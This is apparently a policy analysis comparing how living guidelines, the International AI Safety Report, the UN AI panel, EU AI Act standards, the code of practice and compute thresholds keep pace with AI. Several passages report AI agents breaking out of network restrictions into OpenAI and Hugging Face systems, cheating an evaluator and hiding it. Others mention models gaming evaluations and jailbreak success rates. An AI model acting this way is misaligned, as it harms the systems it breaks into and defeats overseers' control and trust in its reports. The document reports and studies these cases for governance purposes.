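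Organisations that review or adapt a living guideline soon fall behind it. *Therapeutics and COVID‐19* describes how a Scandinavian medical society assessed the seventh version before endorsing the guideline. WHO had replaced that version after 38 days. *The II Brazilian Guidelines for the pharmacological treatment of patients hospitalized* drew on the April 2022 version, which lasted less than three months. The Scandinavian society endorsed the living guideline as a whole, so its doctors could follow later versions without waiting for another assessment. National regulators could similarly approve the procedure for producing and updating an AI standard, but they would be accepting changes they had not seen.

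Copying each new version automatically would also remove a useful check. *Adaptation of WHO COVID-19 guidelines by Caribbean countries and territories* reports that a regional panel considered 13 WHO recommendations, reversed two and changed the strength of five. The panel advised against two antivirals that WHO had conditionally recommended, because they offered a fairly small benefit and were hard to obtain or afford in the region. Such a panel needs time, and it may have to repeat its review whenever WHO changes a recommendation.

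As with the IAEA's peer reviews, anyone checking compliance needs the version that was in force at the time. WHO's archive of dated versions shows that a doctor who gave sotrovimab to a high-risk patient on 15 September 2022 was following its advice, and that one who did so two days later was not. An AI standard would also need a short grace period, because a developer can't repeat months of testing as soon as the standard changes.

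### Why WHO could move so fast

WHO's panel repeatedly assessed whether a drug helped patients with a given severity of illness, and it judged most drugs by the same few outcomes, such as death, hospital admission and the need for a ventilator. Researchers could therefore add each new trial to the existing analysis. An AI safety standard has to cover much more varied questions, including whether a model can help someone make a weapon and whether its safeguards can withstand attack. AI also has no shared measure of harm as clear as deaths within 28 days.

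Large randomised trials also gave the panel evidence that was hard to dispute. Researchers had registered thousands of COVID-19 trials, and a few big ones could test several drugs at once. Evidence about AI safety comes largely from benchmarks and attempts to break safeguards, whose results are easier to dispute. Even the randomised trials of medical AI tend to test old models, and a living document can't shorten that delay because it can add studies quickly only once researchers have finished them.

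The pandemic made people willing to pay for the work and to do it quickly. The Gates Foundation, Norway's public health directorate and Germany funded the guideline, MAGIC contributed work for free, and The BMJ published the summaries. An AI standards body would need funding that outlasted public attention. It would also have more trouble assembling an independent panel, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

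An AI body could still start with a narrow question, such as whether a particular type of safeguard withstands a fixed set of attacks. It could date each answer separately and let it expire unless someone renewed it. This would cover only a small part of AI safety, but the staff could probably keep the answers up to date.

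## The International AI Safety Report and its Key Updates

The *International AI Safety Report* published two short Key Updates between its first two full editions to keep the evidence current. Unlike WHO's COVID-19 guideline, which was non-binding but told doctors what to do, the report does not tell its readers what to do.

### Who writes the report and who can object

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to develop an independent international report on the risks of frontier AI. Britain, the host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, Britain will provide the secretariat until the countries agree on a long-term home for the report.

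The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the founding rules, which give the chair the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts and should meet at least twice during work on each report. The chair tries to reach consensus with the panel. If that fails, he decides. Members who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix, but their countries can't hold up publication.

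The rules also forbid policy recommendations. Because the field moves so quickly, they let the writers use sources that haven't been peer reviewed, which helps keep the evidence recent.

Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a panel member for the second edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The nations include China but not the United States. A year earlier, the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* had named the United States among the countries behind the report. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft still reviewed the 2026 draft. A safety standard for frontier models would be hard to enforce without the American government's support. A summary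 of evidence needs that support less, since American officials can read and use it whether or not they helped to produce it.

The other governments have not committed themselves to much either. Their nominees gave only technical feedback. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the three lead authors, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the first Key Update kept the "backing" of 30 countries. But the disclaimer in the second update says the update does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Backing seems to mean that a country nominated an expert, and perhaps that it wants the series to continue.

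### What came out and when

| Date | Publication | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | – |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition | About 8 months |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and risks | 259 days |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | 41 days |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition | 70 days |

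The founding rules scheduled the first full edition for the last quarter of 2024. It came out about a month late, a very short delay compared with those in the nuclear and shipping cases. The main publications were timed for international summits, with the interim report for Seoul, the first edition for Paris and the second for India. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the October update a bridge to the edition due before the Indian summit.

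No Key Update seems to have appeared in 2026. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) page, last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still cited the February edition. By early December, ten months had passed since that edition, longer than the wait for the first update. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027 (*Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026), so a third edition might come out before then, but nobody seems to have announced one.

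The series may have paused because the UN now has its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs and which published a brief on AI agents in September. It may also be short of people or money. Either way, as with the lapsed medical reviews, readers can't tell whether nothing important has changed or nobody has written an update.

### How an update differs from a full edition

| | Second Key Update | Second full edition |
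|---|---|---|
| Length, with references | About 105,000 characters | About 816,000 characters |
| Subject | Safeguards and risk management | Capabilities, eight kinds of risk, and risk management |
| Writers, besides the chair | 13 | More than 30 |
| Comments from the advisory panel | Yes, technical only | Yes, technical only |
| Other outside readers it thanks | 3 people | 18 companies, about 30 civil society groups and dozens of individuals |

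*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) is about an eighth as long as the full edition. It is short because it covers only part of one subject. For example, it leaves until the 2026 edition the question of how well society could absorb or recover from AI-related harm.

The Key Updates also consulted fewer people than the full edition, though perhaps not as few as the table suggests. The Australian government credits four Australian groups from industry and civil society with contributing to the updates. For the full edition, specialists reviewed early chapter drafts, then the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed the combined text. A small writing team can finish sooner with fewer comments to answer, but it is more likely to miss a mistake or an objection.

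Some of the newest evidence in the report comes through the companies it covers. The second update charts how often attackers can get around a model's safeguards with specially designed inputs. The success rate fell over time but was still about half when attackers had ten tries. The figures come from a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, which the update cites by way of Anthropic, and they cover models from several companies, including Anthropic. Citing them this way is acceptable in a summary if readers know where the figures came from. But a standards body should check them independently before using them to set a maximum allowed success rate, because they came through a company that the limit would bind.

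### Why one report a year was too slow

In the foreword to the first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio wrote that important changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks. In their article about the update, the lead authors gave another reason for publishing it, arguing that people get used to new capabilities quickly and then find it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. A regulator who hears about each new model separately may not notice how much has changed in a year.

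Two findings from the first update show what readers of the January 2025 edition were missing by October:

- In January, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and their importance was uncertain. By October, all the major developers were training general-purpose models to reason in this way. Between January and August, the length of the software tasks that the best systems could finish half the time grew from about 40 minutes of human work to more than two hours.
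- In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies had not shown that the models were dangerous, but they no longer felt able to assume that they were safe.

The second finding would have mattered to anyone drafting a standard. In January 2025, a drafter could have treated such protections as something for future models. By October, three developers had them in place, so the drafter could have examined those protections and asked why other developers were not doing the same.

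The February 2026 edition has gone out of date in similar ways. It described leading systems as reaching gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. By September, models could solve 94% of the much harder FrontierMath problems, up from about a quarter at the time of the first update.

The edition's account of cyberattacks became outdated even faster. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI tools to assist their operations. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human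 Control* page, no human directed the individual steps. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

The February edition had warned that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and the incident partly confirmed that warning. But Bengio and colleagues had described the danger as capabilities going undetected before deployment. These agents did damage earlier, while OpenAI was still training and testing them. A standard based on the February edition might have required thorough tests before release but included few requirements for containing the model during those tests.

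### The evidence age of each text

The first update includes results up to August 2025, about two months before it came out. The second includes a data point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September, just under two months before publication. The full editions presumably also stopped taking evidence about two months before they appeared, though the gap may have been longer because they had many more reviewers.

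| Text | Age at publication (months) | Age later (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 2 (assumed) | 14, when the second edition replaced it |
| First Key Update | 2 | 6, when the second edition came out |
| Second Key Update | 2 | 4, when the second edition came out |
| Second edition | 2 (assumed) | 12 in early December 2026, and still rising |

Someone who relied on the first edition until the second replaced it, 12.2 months later, would have used evidence with an average age of

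2 + 12.2/2 = 8.1 months.

The first update replaced the first edition's account of capabilities after 8.5 months, and the second edition came 3.7 months after that. For a reader who switched to the update as soon as it was available, the average is

2 + (8.5² + 3.7²)/(2 × 12.2) = 5.5 months.

A single short update lowered the average age of the evidence by more than two and a half months on the subjects it covered. Two updates on capabilities, evenly spaced through the year, would have lowered it to about 4 months. The writers instead published both of their updates in the last four months before the new edition, on different subjects.

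These averages are a few months longer than WHO's, but they measure the age of the published evidence, not the age of the models the studies tested.

### Who has used it

Governments have circulated the report. Members of the advisory panel are supposed to promote its findings in their countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. On the day the first edition came out, Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent a copy to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science. Australia's industry department summarises both Key Updates on its website and concludes that AI governance needs more work, but does not name any rule that should change.

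Researchers also use the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws its research proposals from it and from other lists of research priorities. Bengio also sits on the steering committee for the Consensus, so this is not fully independent evidence of the report's influence.

There is little evidence that the report has changed what anyone must do. A letter to a committee, a government web page and a research agenda show that people read it, but none of them changed anyone's obligations. A law or code that cited a Key Update as the reason for changing a test or threshold would be stronger evidence of influence. The report may still have influenced officials who did not cite it, but such effects are hard to trace.

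### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, may write shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed, and may update the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year. Like Bengio's team, it does not make rules or prescribe policy.

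More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, and no country can have more than two members. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. UN staff support the panel, but the UN does not review or approve its findings.

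The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, 120 days after that meeting and just before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. The report's page lists seven subjects, including the economy, human rights and child safety. In February, Bengio's team had cut bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright from the *International AI Safety Report*, partly to avoid overlapping with the panel. The panel's next annual report should be ready for a second conference, in New York in May 2027.

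In the meantime, the panel can publish briefs. Its first, on the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, came out on 21 September 2026, between seven and twelve weeks after the last of the events it describes. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. To save time, it released an unedited version and promised to post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below. The brief is therefore an interim update to the annual report and, in a small way, a living document.

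That was far quicker than the IAEA's amendments after Fukushima, but the brief only had to explain what happened and what it might mean. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they are doing. It also described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle comparable risks, but presented these as options, not recommendations.

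Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. In their view, the agents did what anyone should expect of systems with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They would have put more weight on making companies legally liable. They also object to language that attributes motives to the agents, such as a passage in which agents "willingly" risk their own reward to benefit the group.

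The panel had addressed these points. It called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident, discussed liability, and noted that words such as "cheat" do not imply a humanlike mind. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, which can influence policy even in a text without recommendations. A government that attributes the incident to a flaw in how companies train AI will probably fund research or require new tests, while one that attributes it to negligence may turn to the courts. Under the IAEA's procedure, critics would have had months to raise this before publication. The panel can still respond in a later version, but many readers will see only the first.

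The panel has also had to defend its independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. Members must disclose such interests to the UN. Conflicts of interest do more harm when a body publishes quickly and without outside approval, because readers rely more on its members' judgement.

### Why having no legal force makes an update quick

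Key Updates are not binding, so companies and governments have less reason to fight over their wording. A binding rule about AI agents would need definitions that hold up in court, time for developers to prepare and a decision on who is liable if something goes wrong. A Key Update can report that agents have become better at hiding their actions before any of these issues are settled.

But some texts without legal force are also slow. The IAEA's Safety Guides don't bind states but still take more than two years, because governments know that regulators and review missions will rely on the wording. WHO's COVID-19 guideline contained recommendations but moved much faster, without a meeting of governments to approve them. Speed seems to depend mostly on whether governments have to agree to the text before it comes out. They are more willing to give up the right to approve a text when it contains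 no requirements or recommendations for them.

An earlier proposal for the UN panel would have given that right back to governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an advisory council that would approve each report and could amend its wording, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. This was meant to win political support, since governments would find it awkward to dismiss a finding they had voted for, and countries with few AI researchers would have a say. But such a council would have had to agree on how to describe a serious failure at a leading AI company, and it is hard to imagine it doing so within three months.

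Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, discusses the same tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that governments want assessments that consider political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He warns that institutions lose authority if they get the balance wrong. Both AI bodies have so far leaned towards the scientists, which helps them publish quickly but gives governments less of a stake in the findings.

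The main weakness of an update is that its readers don't have to act on it. At the launch of the UN report, the Secretary-General told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Two days after the September brief, Bengio told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". Neither speech could require governments to act. The UN conference that receives the panel's annual report can't adopt binding rules either, unlike the meeting that the ozone treaty's experts report to.

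The same weakness affects peer review missions. A team that visited an AI developer in October 2026 could have read the September brief, asked how the company contains its agents during tests, and criticized a poor answer. But if the standard covered only tests before release, the team could not have recorded a breach.

One advantage of an update over the other remedies is that nobody can use it to weaken a duty quietly, since it changes none. Dropping a subject could still mislead readers, because a government might assume that a risk missing from the latest edition had gone away. Bengio's team avoided this in 2026 by stating the narrower scope in the foreword and listing the missing subjects in a footnote.

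A standards body could give the updates more influence by linking them to its own procedure. For example, the standard could require the body to decide within 60 days of each update whether to reopen any technical detail, and to publish its reasons. The update would then trigger a decision without determining the result. A stronger rule would require developers to address each new update in their next risk assessment, much as the IAEA now requires nuclear operators to keep up with progress in science. But one sentence in an update could then create months of extra work for a company, so companies would have good reason to lobby the writers over every draft. Giving the updates more force would therefore probably make them slower to write.

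## The EU AI Act: late standards, a negotiated code and thresholds that can be changed

Unlike a Key Update, the European Union's AI Act is binding on companies. To stop it going out of date, its drafters put broad duties in the law and left much of the technical detail to European standards, a code of practice, and a few numbers and lists that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can itself change.

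The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The standards are mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or help decide who gets a loan. The code covers general-purpose models, as does the Act's best-known threshold, 10^25 operations of training compute.

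### Standards that missed two deadlines

Providers of high-risk systems must make them accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, but the Act doesn't set numerical levels. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission checks that it reflects the law, and the EU then lists it in its Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its approach meets the requirements.

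The Commission gave the job to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The dates below come mostly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
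| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and moves the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | JTC 21 misses the second deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears in the Official Journal |

The August deadline was unrealistic when the Commission set it in June, because CEN and CENELEC had already said that the standards would not be ready until 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported in April. The first standard arrived 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline. That is only slightly faster than the IAEA's amendments after Fukushima, which took at least 44 months.

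Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to a complex subject, an already tight timetable and the standards organisations' limited resources. He also says that few European standards committees have been as big or as varied as JTC 21, which works by consensus. Parts of the Act had no counterpart in existing international standards, he adds, so the committee could not simply adopt existing text. The timing probably added to the delay, because the Commission asked for the standards 14 months before the EU published the Act, and the committee began by writing details for requirements that legislators could still change.

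To speed up work on the standards, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, the boards also agreed that a draft could go straight to publication if national bodies voted for it at the public enquiry, the stage at which those bodies comment on it.

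Both changes save time by reducing the number of chances to object. A small group can agree on wording much faster than a large committee, but a national body with no expert in the group has to rely on the enquiry. If the draft then skips its final vote, that body can't use the vote to check whether the drafters dealt with its comments. The IAEA would face the same problem if it dropped its second round of committee review. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

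The measures had produced one finished standard by October 2026. It was EN 18286:2026, on quality management, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The rest were still in development about two months before the target date.

Quality management probably came first because it belongs to the process layer, where people have decades of experience from other industries. A standard on it covers how a company organises its work, including who is responsible, what it records and how it handles problems, and the text ages fairly slowly. Standards for measuring accuracy or resistance to attack are harder to write and will need replacing sooner. European standards normally come up for review within five years, which may suit EN 18286 but is a long time for an AI test method.

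### How the delay moved the law

When the IAEA is late with a new edition, inspectors can still use the old one. JTC 21 was writing its standards for the first time, so there was no earlier edition to use. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them without knowing what regulators would accept.

The EU responded by changing the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the preamble, the legislators name the late standards as a reason. They also blame governments that were slow to set up national authorities, and note that the alternatives to standards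 were late too. (The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver.)

According to agentliability-eu's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026), the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 treated December 2027 as the latest date for the first group, and would have let the duties start earlier once standards and guidance were ready. Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, and they might have had an incentive to delay that work because finishing early would have brought their duties forward. The final law has fixed dates, which removes that incentive as long as everyone believes the dates will hold, but after one postponement some companies may well expect another.

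Some systems will be exempt for much longer than the 16-month delay. If a company puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the new date, the duties apply to that type only once its design changes significantly. Most AI products change often, so many will lose this exemption quickly. But the rule gives companies a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

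The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was 250 days after the proposal and six days before the original deadline. The EU took 41 months to get one technical standard and just over eight to amend the law that the standard supports. Legislators had a hard deadline and needed only majorities, while JTC 21 needed consensus and could miss its deadlines without the Act failing.

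Reopening a law also allows changes unrelated to the original problem. The same amendment replaced a duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI with a weaker duty to support the development of that knowledge. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, passed both changes openly. Still, a body that wanted to correct one technical detail would have good reason to avoid this procedure.

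### A code of practice in nine months

The EU didn't wait for standards on general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. If it requested one in January 2027 and JTC 21 took as long as it did on its first standard, the new standard would arrive in June 2030.

interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains the choice. The Act uses broad terms, such as "state-of-the-art", and would normally have left the details to the standards bodies, but those would have taken years. The duties on providers of general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. A code of practice, which the Act also provides for, could be ready much sooner.

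Independent experts wrote the code, which AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as having three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Bengio was one of the chairs. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, organised the work and gathered contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and public bodies. Work began at the end of September 2024. According to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, drafts followed in November, December and March, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

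Nine months is roughly how long the IAEA takes to publish a draft that its committees have cleared. The Code's drafters also consulted a great many people but, unlike the IAEA, didn't need their agreement. They had to read the comments and decide what to do about them, much as Bengio does with his advisory panel, and then the Commission and the member states judged whether the result was adequate.

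The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so regulators can still decide that a company following it does not comply.

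Until 2026 the Commission could have made a code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, a formal decision on which member states vote in committee. The *Digital Omnibus* removed that power because legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect, so this kind of approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, after taking account of the opinion of a board of member states. This should make it easier to bring a revised Code into use, but it also means the Code will probably never bind a company that hasn't signed it.

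### "State of the art" in place of fixed tests

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Code describes the chapter as containing "state-of-the-art practices" for managing that risk. For example, signatories promise to run evaluations that are at least state of the art, but the chapter doesn't list the benchmarks they must use or the scores they must reach.

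On paper, at least, this wording keeps the duty current with the science, even when a test stops being useful. The Code did not need amending when OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, but a signatory that kept relying on that test alone would have found it harder to call its evaluations state of the art.

In practice, the company first judges what the state of the art is, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement. No dated edition defines the state of the art, so a reviewer has to work out what a competent developer would have known at the time of the review, which is harder than checking against a list. The companies bound by the duty also have partial control over what it requires, because much of the evidence for the state of the art is what leading developers do. If they all dropped an expensive kind of test, the standard could fall without any change to the text.

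Earlier plans for the Code included key performance indicators to check whether companies had kept their commitments. The chairs left them out of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), tightened the reporting duties instead, and warned readers not to expect indicators in the final version. Indicators might have become outdated quickly, but they would have given outsiders something to check companies against.

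Critics thought the final text gave companies too much freedom. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes the Future Society, a policy group, which complained that providers had won "unilateral discretion" over the most basic parts of risk management, including their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. A group of EU lawmakers objected to last-minute removals, but an industry association still called the burden on providers disproportionate. The critics seem to have the better case on companies' freedom, since the chairs had dropped the indicators.

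The Code does require signatories to reassess their own frameworks for managing risk at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think theframework no longer works, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*.

The broad wording had its first real use in 2026. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission could ask all this without amending anything,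 but it hasn't yet shown that it can use a poor answer to find that a company broke the rules.

### The Code's own review

The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first review is therefore due by about the summer of 2027. Dastra, a compliance software company, says the office is also expected to propose a streamlined way of updating the Code.

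By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have revised the Code. The text was then almost 17 months old. If the drafters took in little new evidence after the third draft, about four months before publication, the evidence behind it was about 21 months old. Suppose that the review starts on time and a revision takes another nine months. The first version would then last 33 months, and its average evidence age would be

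4 + 33/2 = 20.5 months.

That is far better than the nuclear or shipping rules, but much worse than WHO's COVID-19 guideline. The phrase "state of the art" makes up for some of the lag, but it can't add a subject that the drafters left out.

In the meantime, the European Commission has published guidance on what the existing text means. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under the Code, companies must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The guidance analyses the commitment's wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

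The checklist is a quick way to make a vague commitment checkable, and companies will probably welcome it. But it isn't part of the Code they signed. If the AI Office came to treat it as the test of compliance, the Office would in effect have revised the Code without repeating the consultation that produced it. The IAEA's explanations of "practical elimination" raised the same problem.

### A threshold the Commission can change

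The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, meaning single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the 2026 amendments marked.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

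The Commission can change the threshold, add benchmarks and other indicators, and update the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act. This is a measure that the Commission adopts alone, under a power that Parliament and the Council gave it in advance. It works like this:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act.
2. It notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this by another three.
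3. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both confirm that they won't object.

As with the shipping rules, silence counts as consent, but no country can opt out. Objecting is also fairly hard, because Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including absentees, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. They can block a delegated act but not rewrite it. Either can also revoke the power to adopt such acts altogether at any time. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

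As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the threshold, and the *Digital Omnibus* left it at 10^25. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", but the Commission has no deadline for deciding whether an update is needed. The IAEA's long-term plan also lacked such a deadline until the Commission on Safety Standards added a review every five years.

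A second, lower threshold is easier to change. In its guidelines on the Act, the Commission uses 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. Because that number is in guidance, the Commission can revise it without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, but a company deciding whether it has any duties under this part of the Act will look there first.

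### Why a compute threshold ages

Training compute was a reasonable measure because developers can estimate it before training, it doesn't depend on how much effort testers make, and for years models trained with more of it were generally more capable. The link between training compute and capability has weakened because a model can now gain a lot of capability from computation used after its release.

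A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the threshold. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A short answer of 1,000 tokens therefore uses about 2 × 10^14 operations. If the same model first writes out 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 2 × 10^16, a hundred times as much, and may solve problems that it would otherwise have got wrong. None of this counts towards the threshold. A billion of those long answers would use more computation than the threshold allows for training, and the model would still be below it.

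The EU's measure covers some of the newer methods. Under the Act's preamble, training compute includes computation used to improve a model before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Computation used to train a model to reason at length should therefore count, even though the computation it later uses to reason does not.

Better training methods cause a separate problem. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year, a developer who needed 10^25 operations at the start would need only 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, and its equally capable model would fall well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies train models that exceed the threshold but are much less capable than the frontier models. No single threshold solves both problems, because lowering it would cover the efficient models along with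 many ordinary ones, and raising it would exclude ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones.

The delegated power allows the Commission to rely more on benchmarks, but some of the coding tests described earlier stopped being useful in less time than the longest objection period. A measure of the computation a model uses when it runs would stay useful for longer, but it depends on how customers run the model, which a developer can't know before training. For now, the threshold is probably best used as a first filter, with the Commission designating capable models that fall below it.

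Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.

### California's yearly review

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, also uses a compute threshold but has a different procedure for changing it. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and that total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other major modifications. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

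*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Legislating early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies ways to check it. The evidence can then inform later rules.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department has to consider, among other things, thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will apply to it. It can't change the definitions itself, because that requires both houses to pass a bill and the governor to sign it or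 let it become law.

| | EU delegated act | Amending the AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the change | The Commission | The Commission | The department recommends, then a legislator introduces a bill |
| Who has to agree | Nobody, but Parliament or the Council can block it | Parliament and the Council | Both houses and, normally, the governor |
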